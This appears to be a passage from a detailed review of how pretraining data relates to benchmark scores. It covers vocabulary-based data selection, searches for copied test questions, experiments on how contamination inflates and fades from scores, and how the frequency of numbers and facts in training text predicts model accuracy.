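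Xie and colleagues trained an existing model further on selected text, then on each of eight labelled datasets. Across eight selection methods, those that brought the text closer to the target in words and word pairs tended to give better results (r = 0.82). Replacing the text selected for each dataset with the worst of the eight datasets' selections lowered results by 6% on average. Xie and colleagues nonetheless describe the overlap that word and word-pair counts capture as superficial.

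*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, introduced benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which compares meanings instead of counting words. A neural network turns each benchmark question, and each document in a sample of 10 million, into an embedding, a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. BETR ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and keeps each document's best rank. It then trains a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth and applies the classifier to the whole corpus.

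The table compares the methods on DCLM.

| Selection | UCE against the seven tasks (bits) | Targeted, 1.34B (%) | Out-of-target, 1.34B (%) | Targeted, 3.33B (%) | Out-of-target, 3.33B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.17 | 58.85 | 46.57 | 62.95 | 48.75 |
| UCE-filter | 10.92 | 62.49 | 46.22 | 66.26 | 49.56 |
| DSIR | 11.08 | 59.85 | 43.79 | 63.01 | 46.23 |
| BETR | 11.08 | 62.96 | 41.35 | 65.53 | 43.65 |

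DSIR and BETR each lowered UCE by 0.09 bits. The smaller model gained one point from DSIR and more than four from BETR. BETR slightly beat the UCE-filter, although it lowered UCE only about a third as much. The larger model gained almost nothing from DSIR. On FineWeb-Edu, DSIR lowered UCE by 0.12 bits, but the larger model's targeted accuracy barely differed from its accuracy with random text (62.77% against 62.80%).

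Document length probably explains much of DSIR's poor results. DSIR scores a document by adding up a term for every word and word pair, and these terms are negative on average in ordinary web text, so long documents tend to score lower. The documents it chose from DCLM average about 350 tokens, compared with about 1,800 for the UCE-filter. When Kim and colleagues averaged the terms instead of adding them, the smaller DCLM model scored 62.88% on the targeted tasks, compared with 62.39% for the UCE-filter with the same seed. Evidently, selected text can match a benchmark's words better than random text does but lose the benefit because of another defect that UCE doesn't measure.

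A third comparison used a variant of the UCE-filter that scores each word by its probability given the two preceding words. On DCLM, this three-word filter lowered UCE by 0.18 bits, compared with 0.27 bits for the UCE-filter measured the same way. With one matched seed, the smaller model scored 62.39% on the targeted tasks with either filter and 58.26% with random text, so the UCE-filter's larger reduction in UCE did not raise the score.

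Accuracy can therefore rise a lot without a large fall in UCE, and a smaller fall does not guarantee any gain. None of these selections raised accuracy while leaving UCE unchanged, so they don't show whether a gain requires some fall in UCE. The pooled measure also mostly reflects HellaSwag and SWAG, while ARC-Challenge makes up only 0.7% of the pool. BETR raised the smaller DCLM model's score on ARC-Challenge from 34.22% to 43.34% and lowered its score on SWAG from 52.19% to 47.75%. It could have matched ARC-Challenge's vocabulary very closely with hardly any effect on the pooled figure.

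### Switching the target

The UCE-filter may just find better text, which would help on any test. To check, Kim and colleagues ran the filter again with BoolQ, Social IQA and LAMBADA as its targets, and trained the larger model on the text it selected. For DCLM, the average accuracies were as follows.

| Text selected to match | Original seven tasks (%) | BoolQ, Social IQA and LAMBADA (%) |
|---|---|---|
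| Original seven tasks | 66.26 | 59.44 |
| BoolQ, Social IQA and LAMBADA | 61.27 | 59.62 |
| Nothing (random) | 62.95 | 58.42 |

Selecting text for the three new targets lowered accuracy on the original seven by 1.68 points compared with random text. On FineWeb-Edu the loss was 1.67 points. General quality cannot explain this loss, because generally better text would have raised accuracy on the original seven too.

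The choice of target made little difference to scores on the three new targets, whereas it determined whether scores on the original seven rose or fell. On the new three, models trained on text selected for the original seven scored almost as well as models trained on text selected for the new three. The gap was 0.18 points with DCLM text and 0.55 with FineWeb-Edu text, and both selections beat random text.

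The test also can't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of subject matter, because changing the filter's target changes both. LAMBADA's passages come from novels and Social IQA describes social interactions, while most of the original seven tasks concern science or physical activity. Matching the vocabulary of the three benchmarks will therefore select more text about people and less about science. A model could then do worse on ARC-Easy because its training text contains fewer of the benchmark's words or because it contains less science.

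### A case at 30 billion parameters

Kim and colleagues also tried the filter on a much larger in-house model with 30 billion parameters. They took it partway through pretraining and continued its pretraining in two separate runs. One run used about 2 trillion tokens of the normal production mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and supervised data. The other used only 200 billion tokens of the same mixture, with the web pages filtered.

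The long run raised the MMLU score from 71.17% to 75.61%. The short run used a tenth of the text and reached 74.28%, about 70% of that improvement. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, the short run scored 48.81% and the long run 48.64%, which Kim and colleagues treat as a tie. They warn that each result on both benchmarks comes from a single seed. They did not audit the mixture for copied test questions beyond their usual production checks.

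A bigger problem is that the comparison has no run on 200 billion tokens of the unfiltered mixture. Models often improve quickly at the start of a new training stage and slowly after that. Without that third run, nobody can tell how much of the short run's success came from the filter and how much would have come from any 200 billion tokens of good text.

### Wording or subject matter

The UCE-filter's gains have at least two possible explanations. The model may become more familiar with the tests' wording and so predict their text better, without gaining more knowledge of their subjects. Or the filter may pick pages on the same subjects as the tests, and in similar genres, and the model may learn from those pages. For example, searching for the words "magma", "mantle" and "core" is a decent way to find pages about geology.

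Both explanations can be true, and for some words they are hard to tell apart even in principle. Any large amount of text about photosynthesis, for example, will contain the word "photosynthesis". But the two explanations predict different results in several experiments.

If the gains come from matching the benchmark's wording, they should increase with the closeness of the match, whichever method selected the text. Rewriting the questions in less familiar words should shrink the gains, and pages on irrelevant subjects should help if they use the benchmark's words. If the gains come from subject matter, relevant pages should help even when their vocabulary is different, and the gains should persist after rewording and carry over to new questions on the same subjects.

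Kim and colleagues' comparison of selection methods bears on the first of these predictions. It goes against a simple wording account, because BETR's gain is far too large for its fall in pooled UCE to explain. The wording account also has to explain why training would favor the right option, since the filter counts wrong options as much as right ones. If training raised the probability of all the options equally, the model's choice would stay the same.

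Unfamiliarity with the question format seems to explain little of the gain. When Kim and colleagues put five solved examples in each prompt, selected text still raised the smaller DCLM model's score on the targeted tasks by 3.28 points, compared with 3.64 points without examples. Copied questions do not explain much of the gain either, since most of it remained after they removed documents that shared long phrases with the benchmarks and retrained.

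The evidence for subject matter comes mainly from other work. Mizrahi and colleagues used BETR to choose training text for 7-billion-parameter models, targeting one benchmark at a time. The model targeted at ARC-Easy scored 48.1% on MMLU, while those targeted at HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference, scored 28.7% and 27.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Training text chosen for one test of knowledge thus helped on another. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, the model targeted at that benchmark scored 48.8%, and the HellaSwag model scored 15.6%. Familiar wording alone probably could not supply the missing facts.

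*DAiSy* (2026) selects documents during training by how useful they seem for a target set. With benchmarks as the target, the method favored science, academic, food and marketing pages. Using educational web pages as the target also improved benchmark scores, although they contained no benchmark questions. *Topic Over Source* (2025) found that adjusting the mix of topics in the training text improved scores on nine tasks more than adjusting the mix of sources. Subject matter therefore probably accounts for part of the gains, but none of these results isolates its effect, because changing the topic also changes the vocabulary.

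Separating the effect of wording from that of subject matter and genre would require an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. *Organize the Web* (2025) provides much of the method. It sorts web pages by topic and, separately, by format, which gives 576 combinations, such as news articles about health. It then fixes how much text to take from each combination and applies a quality filter within it. A researcher could replace the quality filter with the UCE-filter. If the gain disappeared with the mix of topics and formats fixed, that would be strong evidence that it came from subject matter and genre. If the gain remained, wording would look more important, although a narrower choice of subject within each topic could still be responsible.

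Kim and colleagues have not run that experiment. They suggest two others as further work: paraphrasing the test questions, and restricting UCE to the words most characteristic of a benchmark. Until someone runs such tests on these models, the fairest reading is that choosing text by its words raised the scores, but that we don't know how much of the rise is due to the words themselves.

### Choosing data by benchmark score

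Developers can fit their training text to benchmarks without a UCE-filter. They commonly try several ways of selecting text, train a model on each selection and keep the method whose model scores best. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, DCLM's classifier came from such a search, in which its developers tested candidate sets of good text against benchmarks. Newer methods target benchmarks explicitly. *OPUS* (2026), for example, steers selection throughout training with a 30-million-token set of the documents most similar to benchmark examples. *Organize the Web* targeted MMLU and HellaSwag when choosing its mix of topics and formats, according to *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026).

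Choosing training text to match a benchmark is a sensible way to build a model for known tasks, but it becomes a problem when the developer presents the same scores as evidence of general ability. Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, using BETR to select one model's training text to match ten standard benchmarks. That model came first on those ten, averaging 66.5%, against 64.8% for a model trained on text that DCLM's classifier had selected. On 39 other benchmarks the order reversed, with the BETR model averaging 44.2% and the other 46.3%.

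The remedy is to keep some benchmarks out of the selection process entirely, including the informal part where a developer looks at the scores and tries again. These benchmarks must be able to show a loss, which CommonsenseQA could not do for Kim and colleagues' models, and they should differ from the targets in subject and genre. That difference made LAMBADA the most revealing of the four out-of-target tasks. BETR lowered the smaller DCLM model's LAMBADA score by 17.7 points while raising its average on the targeted benchmarks.

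Targeting a wide range of benchmarks seems to reduce the damage. When Mizrahi and colleagues aimed BETR at the 39 other benchmarks instead of the ten standard ones, the model averaged 46.4% on the 39 and 65.0% on the ten. Both scores are slightly higher than those of the model trained with DCLM's classifier.

Selection can also unintentionally make copied test questions more common in the training text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, planted benchmark samples among ordinary documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier consistently ranked the benchmark samples near the top. If a developer kept only the top-ranked 5% of documents, a leaked question would be about 20 times as likely to appear in a batch of training text.

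## Searching training text for copied test questions

Word coverage cannot show whether a benchmark has leaked, so researchers look for copied questions by searching the corpus for long sequences of words from the benchmark. The results depend heavily on how long a sequence must be to count as a match and how much of the corpus they search.

### The 13-gram rule

The best-known rule comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had tried to delete benchmark text from the training corpus, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Its researchers therefore searched for the remaining overlap after training. They flagged a test item if any run of 13 words in it also occurred in the training text, or, for items shorter than 13 words, if the whole item did. Then they scored GPT-3 on the unflagged items alone. A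 lower score on those items would suggest that copied questions had inflated the original score.

One rule flags training text that shares thirteen consecutive words with a test question, because a match that long is rarely a coincidence. A geology page stating that Earth's core is primarily composed of iron and nickel shares only six consecutive words with the ARC question about Earth's core, so the rule does not flag it.

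The rule flagged more than half of the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed without them. Many of the flags were harmless. The rule flagged over 90% of items in three reading tests (QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP), but in every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained the source passage without the question and answer. It flagged 29% of items on PIQA, and GPT-3 scored three points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may have been easier. LAMBADA seemed to have substantial genuine copying, but GPT-3's score on the unflagged items was within half a point of its score on the full test.

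The rule can also miss a word-for-word copy of a question. The question about Earth's core has 11 words, or 15 with its four options. Those 15 words contain three runs of 13, and each includes "basalt iron" straight after the question. A quiz page that printed the same question with lettered options, or with another option first, would contain none of these runs.

### Choosing a rule by its effect on scores

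Other developers have used different rules, which Singh and colleagues list. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if more than 70% of its eight-token runs occurred in the corpus. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each item. For Llama 2, Meta allowed up to four substituted tokens within a match, so a copy with one number changed could still count as one long match.

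These rules can score the same item very differently. Suppose an item has 20 tokens. One web page contains the first eight, an unrelated page contains the next eight, and the last four match nothing.

| Rule | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Token match | Tokens inside any matching run | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| N-gram match | Eight-token runs that occur in the corpus | 2 of 13, or 15% |
| Longest match | Tokens in the single longest matching run | 8 of 20, or 40% |

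Singh and colleagues introduced the longest-match rule because scattered fragments from different pages can add up to a high score even when nobody copied the question. They compared the rules by asking which one flags the items that help a model. Their measure, the estimated performance gain, is accuracy on the whole benchmark minus accuracy on the unflagged items. If a model scores 60% overall and 52% on the unflagged items, the gain is eight points. For each model and benchmark, they chose the flagging threshold that made this gain largest relative to its standard error.

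They applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family. With the longest-match rule, they found a significant gain in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with between 33 and 37 for the other rules. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gains reached 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These gains are far larger than those developers had usually reported.

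One reason for the difference was the requirement for long matching runs. On PIQA, 67.9% of items scored above zero with a minimum run of eight tokens, but only 33.8% did with a minimum of ten, even though the items excluded by the longer minimum also contributed to the gain. The GPT-3 rule is stricter still, because it requires 13 matching words, which usually make more than 13 tokens. Ignoring runs that occurred only once in the corpus also missed items that mattered. Allowing substituted tokens hardly changed which items ranked as most contaminated.

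These gains are only correlations, because Singh and colleagues did not retrain a model without the flagged text. They acknowledge that picking the threshold with the clearest effect favors rules that happen to flag easy questions. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which they scored in the cloze format, counting scattered matches predicted success better than counting only the longest match. They suspect that any page containing a phrase from the right answer makes that answer a little more probable, even if the page has nothing to do with the question. If so, the effect comes from familiar wording and is much closer to what word frequencies measure than to a leaked test.

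### Searching a whole corpus

Checking millions of runs of words against terabytes of text requires an index. One kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the first three entries point to "a", "ana" and "anana". All occurrences of a string are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can count them by finding where the block starts and ends. In "banana", two neighboring entries point to text that begins with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice.

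Such a list takes up several times as much space as the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, instead used the FM-index, a structure common in DNA research. It keeps only one in 32 of the list's entries, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which a program can work out the others. The index is 44% the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, including all of DCLM-baseline, the filtered version of the DCLM corpus.

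The search covered up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. It used overlapping strings of 50 characters from each question, or from the passage in a reading test, with one string starting at each word. An item counted as dirty if at least 80% of its strings occurred in the corpus, clean if fewer than 20% did, and suspicious in between. The question about Earth's core yields four strings, the first being "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the". All four would have to occur for the item to be dirty, since three out of four is only 75%. The search did not include the answer options, so lettering or reordering them would not change an item's label.

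In DCLM-baseline, 40.1% of the items from SQuAD, a reading test, were dirty, meaning that they appeared almost whole. So were 32.6% of ARC-Challenge, 32.3% of ARC-Easy and 27.7% of MMLU. The figure was 0.2% for GSM8K and zero for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, although 34% of HellaSwag's items were suspicious.

Xu and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, sort the dirty items by what the matching page contained. In DCLM-baseline, the page had the question and the correct answer in the same form as the benchmark for 82.6% of these items, the answer in other words for 2.1%, and no answer for 10.9%. About 1% were false positives, compared with about 3% in the two other corpora checked this way. One false positive was the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a line in an unrelated conversation. GPT-4o-mini was given only about 850 characters around each match, so it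 would have missed an answer key at the bottom of a long quiz page.

Test questions reach the web through quiz sites, papers that quote an example, and new datasets built from old ones. A single source can greatly change a benchmark's contamination rate. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public table of results, lists the dirty share of GSM8K as 0.7% in one Common Crawl snapshot from 2025, 74.2% in the next one listed and 7.3% in the one after that. In an earlier snapshot, Xu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches to one derived dataset, whose makers had deliberately put errors into the solutions. A contamination rate therefore applies only to the corpus that was searched, and a high rate need not mean that the right answers leaked.

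### An audit of the corpora behind the word counts

Kim and colleagues searched for copied questions in the four corpora whose words they had counted. They sampled up to one million documents from each corpus and applied a 13-word rule to 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks, taking each item's passage, question and options together. This audit is the most direct test of whether word coverage tracks contamination. The table shows some of its results beside Xu and colleagues' rates.

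| Benchmark | Items with a 13-word match, DCLM sample (%) | Items with a 13-word match, FineWeb-Edu sample (%) | Dirty test items, all of DCLM-baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3.07 | 11.25 | – |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 4.91 | – |
| MMLU | 0.64 | 1.39 | 27.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.08 | 0.04 | 32.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.06 | 32.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.00 | 0.02 | 15.6 |
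| Social IQA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 |

All 12 benchmarks except BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their items in every sample. Mass coverage is about 99.8% or higher for all ten benchmarks on which Chung and Kim compared their corpora, including SciQ, for which the audit found many matches, and SWAG, for which it found none in any of the four samples. Mass coverage varies too little between benchmarks to show which tests have leaked.

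The audit's low percentages don't show that the full corpora are nearly free of copies. Kim and colleagues' DCLM source has 630 million documents, so a sample of one million has about a 1 in 630 chance of including any particular page. If 30% of ARC-Easy questions each appeared on exactly one page, the sample would contain about 0.05% of the questions, roughly what the audit found. The difference in the amount of text searched could by itself explain most of the gap between the two sets of ARC figures, though the matching rules and the choice of items also differ.

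BoolQ's high rate is less worrying than it looks. Each BoolQ question comes with its passage, so having seen the passage before does not reveal whether the answer is yes or no. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) supports this. The researchers added benchmark text to pretraining corpora and found that scores rose significantly when they included the correct answers, but not when they added the text alone.

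The samples of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu contained almost no matches for SWAG, Social IQA and LAMBADA, yet when Chung and Kim compared models trained on different corpora, the corpus with the lower UCE still produced the better model on those tests. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain the link between UCE and scores on them. It is harder to dismiss for SciQ and MMLU, because FineWeb-Edu has both the most matches and the highest scores. Kim and colleagues do not rule out that copied text contributed.

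### Removing the matches

Kim and colleagues also checked whether copied questions could explain the gains from their UCE-filter. They dropped the test items that their 13-word scan had flagged and recalculated the scores. For the models trained on DCLM text, this removed 161 of 36,934 items. The smaller model's gain over randomly selected text went from 4.13 to 4.16 points, and the larger model's from 3.11 to 3.16. The gains on FineWeb-Edu changed just as little.

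So few items could not have produced a four-point gain. A more serious concern is that the scan may have missed some copies. It flagged only eight ARC-Easy items, whereas Xu and colleagues classified about a third of their ARC-Easy sample as dirty in DCLM-baseline. If their rate is roughly right for the text these models learned from, many copied questions remained in the test.

The second check avoids most of this problem. Kim and colleagues searched all 630 million DCLM documents and deleted every one that shared a 13-word run with any benchmark item, about 800,000 documents (0.13%). They then selected text again and trained new 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch.

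| Accuracy on the seven targeted tasks (%) | UCE-filter | Random text | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DCLM | 62.39 | 58.26 | 4.13 |
| Cleaned DCLM | 62.17 | 58.77 | 3.40 |

The gain shrank by 0.73 points, mostly because the model trained on random text improved by 0.51. Deleting copied questions should not raise a score, so that improvement is probably noise. The UCE-filter's score fell by 0.22 points, which is less than the usual variation between training seeds. Both rows come from a single seed.

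Kim and colleagues conclude that they ruled out contamination as the explanation for the gain. This is slightly too strong, because the cleaning could have missed reworded questions and short questions with lettered options. But contamination could explain the 3.4-point gain only if many copies remained and were concentrated in the documents that the filter is more likely to keep.

### What copied questions do to a score

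Finding a copied question in a corpus does not show that the model benefited from it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the benefit by planting questions in training text. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of the text, and inserted others between four and 144 times each, at random points. They then trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and scored them by likelihood. The accuracies below are for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a widely used guideline named after the Chinchilla model.

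| Parameters | Questions never inserted (%) | Inserted 4 times (%) | Inserted 12 times (%) | Inserted 144 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 96.45 |
| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 95.40 |

Four copies of the test questions in the training text raised the 774-million-parameter model's accuracy by more than 15 points, although one copy of 10,000 questions made up only about 0.003% of that text.

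Further training on new text can remove the advantage a model gains from test questions in its training data. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model and then continued with clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of further training, the model did no better on questions inserted 144 times than on questions that were never inserted. The clean text had to be new, since some of the advantage remained when they cycled through the same 100 million tokens. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training of a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that rise disappeared over the next 25,000 training steps, or 13% of the remaining training.

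Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all of a model's internal numbers slightly at every step. If step *i* has learning rate γᵢ and the decay setting is λ, the share of an early update that directly survives is

w = Πᵢ (1 − γᵢλ)

where the product runs over all later steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of the update, and after 100,000 steps about 5% is left. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, the effect of copied questions faded even faster than this. By the same calculation, they estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training text by the end.

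Contamination seems powerful in some of these results and harmless in others. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, reconcile them by treating contamination as a dose. The dose is the share of the training text that consists of benchmark tokens, and the response is the effect on the score. The strength of the response depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss). Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so memorising a test that is a tiny fraction of the text barely reduces the loss. Adding new text makes that fraction smaller, and adding parameters makes memorising easier, so four copies can change the score greatly in one training run and not at all in another.

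This explains most of Bordt and colleagues' pattern, though a dose averaged over the whole run doesn't show when the copies appeared. They found that, with the same number of copies, questions spread evenly through training inflated scores more than questions bunched near the beginning or the end. *Hubble* (2025) was designed to establish the dilution effect in larger models. Its models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without planted text.

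Tests that require written answers seem to need many more copies in the training text than multiple-choice tests do before scores rise. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. Scores stayed near zero with up to about ten copies and jumped at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies amount to about 2% of its training text. Under likelihood scoring, a model only has to prefer the right option slightly, but to write a solution it has to produce perhaps hundreds of tokens without going wrong. If a model samples each token and gives the memorised one a probability of 0.99, it reproduces a 200-token solution intact only about 13% of the time.

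Copied test questions may affect scores again even after a model forgets them during pretraining. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared contaminated and clean versions of small Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, the contaminated model's lead jumped when it was trained on the questions and disappeared as training continued. Later training to answer questions could widen the gap again, to as much as 4% for the smallest model.

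Kim and colleagues' models were unlikely to forget copied test questions during training. In the UCE-filter experiments, the larger models saw about 21 tokens per parameter and the smaller ones about 52, not far from the range in which four copies added 15 points in Bordt and colleagues' experiments. Dilution alone would not have made copied questions harmless, so Kim and colleagues' results depend on the cleaned-corpus experiment.

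### Why word counts and copy searches disagree

Copied questions hardly affect a corpus's word frequencies. When Kim and colleagues deleted some 800,000 matching documents and selected text again, UCE changed by at most 0.005 bits, about a fiftieth of the UCE-filter's effect on the same corpus. No one could have told from the word counts alone which corpus contained the test questions, so high word coverage is not evidence of copying.

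A 13-gram scan that finds no matches is not evidence that a test differs greatly from the training text. The audit found no match for any SWAG item in any of its four samples, but nearly all of SWAG's words occur in those corpora, and the UCE-filter raised SWAG scores.

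## How often the numbers and facts in a question appear in training text

A corpus can contain the fact a question needs thousands of times even when a search for copies of the question finds nothing. Word counts don't reveal this either, because a question's ordinary words usually far outnumber the one or two that decide the answer. Two studies from 2022 counted how often the deciding content appeared in the training text. One counted numbers, and the other counted people, places and things. Both found that models did better when that content was more frequent, but this means something different for arithmetic than for factual recall.

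### Arithmetic with frequent and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models. All three were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text. The researchers counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, and how often terms appear within five words of each other. For "What is 23 times 18?", they could look up how often 23 appears, how often it appears near 18, and how often it appears near the answer, 414.

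The multiplication and addition tests had 5,000 questions each, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Other tests asked for conversions between units of time. For each test, Razeghi and colleagues subtracted accuracy on the rarest tenth of the terms from accuracy on the most frequent tenth. The table gives some results for GPT-J with eight solved examples in the prompt. A pair is either the two numbers in an arithmetic question or a number and its unit of time.

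| Task | Accuracy (%) | Gap between frequent and rare pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9 | 80.8 |
| Addition | 89.6 | 26.5 |
| Years to months | 45.4 | 55.0 |
| Decades to years | 99.6 | 0.0 |

Counting only how often the first number appeared gave nearly as large an accuracy gap in multiplication, 74.6 points. With two solved examples, accuracy differed by more than 20 points between questions that began with 24 and questions that began with 23. Even the rarer numbers in these tests occur millions of times in the Pile. OpenAI had searched GPT-3's training text for the sums as exact phrases, found few, and argued that the model was not reciting memorised sums. Razeghi and colleagues replied that exact-phrase searches miss much simpler patterns.

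They took the gaps as a reason to doubt that the models were reasoning. Long multiplication takes the same steps for 23 as for 24, so a model that had learned it should be about equally accurate with both, even if one number appears more often in the training text. Converting decades to years fits this argument. The rule is to add a zero, and GPT-J applied it almost perfectly, so the gap between common and rare numbers disappeared.

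Part of the multiplication gap probably arises because the most frequent numbers in ordinary text are mostly small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. For example, 2 × 18 is easier than 87 × 18. Tokenisers also tend to split longer numbers into more pieces. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-analysis of a test of mathematical word problems, adds up the logarithms of the numbers in each question as a single measure of rarity and splitting, so it can't separate their effects. Size doesn't explain the difference between 23 and 24, though 24 has more small factors, which might help. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim.

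If a model were still more accurate on common numbers than on rare numbers of equal difficulty, that would be evidence against it using a general procedure that works equally well on all numbers. It wouldn't show that the model had memorised a table of products, since the model might have an imperfect procedure and have been trained more on common numbers. Equal accuracy wouldn't prove that the model can multiply either, because a large model could memorise all 5,000 products.

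Newer models make so few mistakes on easy arithmetic that there is little room for a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested base models on simple addition and subtraction, and two Llama 3 models made no mistakes. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.5% on addition. Even if all its mistakes had fallen on the tenth of the questions with the rarest numbers, its accuracy there would have been only 15 points lower than on the rest. The same study found separate pathways inside the models for different digit positions, which looks more like a procedure than a lookup table.

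Training for reasoning reduces the effect of frequency but may not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 was more accurate on probable examples and tasks than on improbable ones, and used fewer reasoning tokens on the probable ones.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated which documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not to simple mathematical questions. For the mathematical questions, many showed how to do that kind of calculation, with a formula or code. The search covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining text, so some answers may have appeared elsewhere in it.

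### Counting the documents that contain a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model can't work out that the answer is Oasis, so it has to learn this from text. The question also shows how much the measured frequency of a fact depends on what a researcher counts.

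| What the researcher counts | Documents |
|---|---|
| The word "oasis" | 3,000 |
| The word "boardwalk" | 2,000 |
| Both words | 12 |
| Oasis, the band | 400 |
| The Boardwalk, the club | 5 |
| The band and the club together | 3 |
| A statement that the band first played there | 2 |

Word coverage is complete here, because the corpus contains every word of the question and the answer, but only two pages in a million state the fact. Most of the pages with "oasis" may be about deserts and spas. Counting only pages with both words doesn't help much, since chance alone would produce about six of them (3,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000), and several may describe seaside hotels.

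Researchers use entity linking to count mentions of the band Oasis rather than every use of the word "oasis". A program uses the text around a name to match it to a database entry, so "Oasis" near "album" counts as the band. The researchers then count the documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's entity. They use this co-occurrence count as a proxy for how often the fact appears, assuming that a document mentioning both entities will often say how they are related.

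In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how often the facts in a question appear in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They checked 300 of the matched documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

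The counts predicted accuracy well despite these errors. On TriviaQA, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when its corpus had around ten matching documents, and more than 55% when it had around 10,000. Counts of a single entity also correlated with accuracy, but only because well-known entities appear with other entities more often. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count of either entity alone no longer predicted accuracy. A thousand more pages about Oasis would probably not help a model answer the Boardwalk question if none of them mentioned the club.

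Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether training on matching documents caused models to answer correctly. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every matching document from C4, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on all of C4 on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the model trained on what remained also had less text to learn from, but Kandpal and colleagues describe the overall drop in performance from this as slight.

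How facts rank by frequency seems to depend little on the choice of corpus. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by their number of matching documents in each of five corpora, and the rank correlations between corpora were 0.87 to 0.97. A researcher who cannot see a model's training text can therefore use public text to get a reasonable idea of which facts are common in the training text.

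Later work made the counts more accurate. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) annotated all of English Wikipedia and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on it. Their programs identified what phrases like "the team" refer to, and whether "Buffalo" means the city or its football team. As searches returned more passages, the share about the right entity stayed above 97%, but it fell to 27% for a search that only matched any of the entity's names, ignoring capitals. The number of passages containing both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than either entity's own count or Wikipedia page views. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the same kind of count also correlates with how regular a model's internal representation of a relation is, such as the relation between countries and their capitals.

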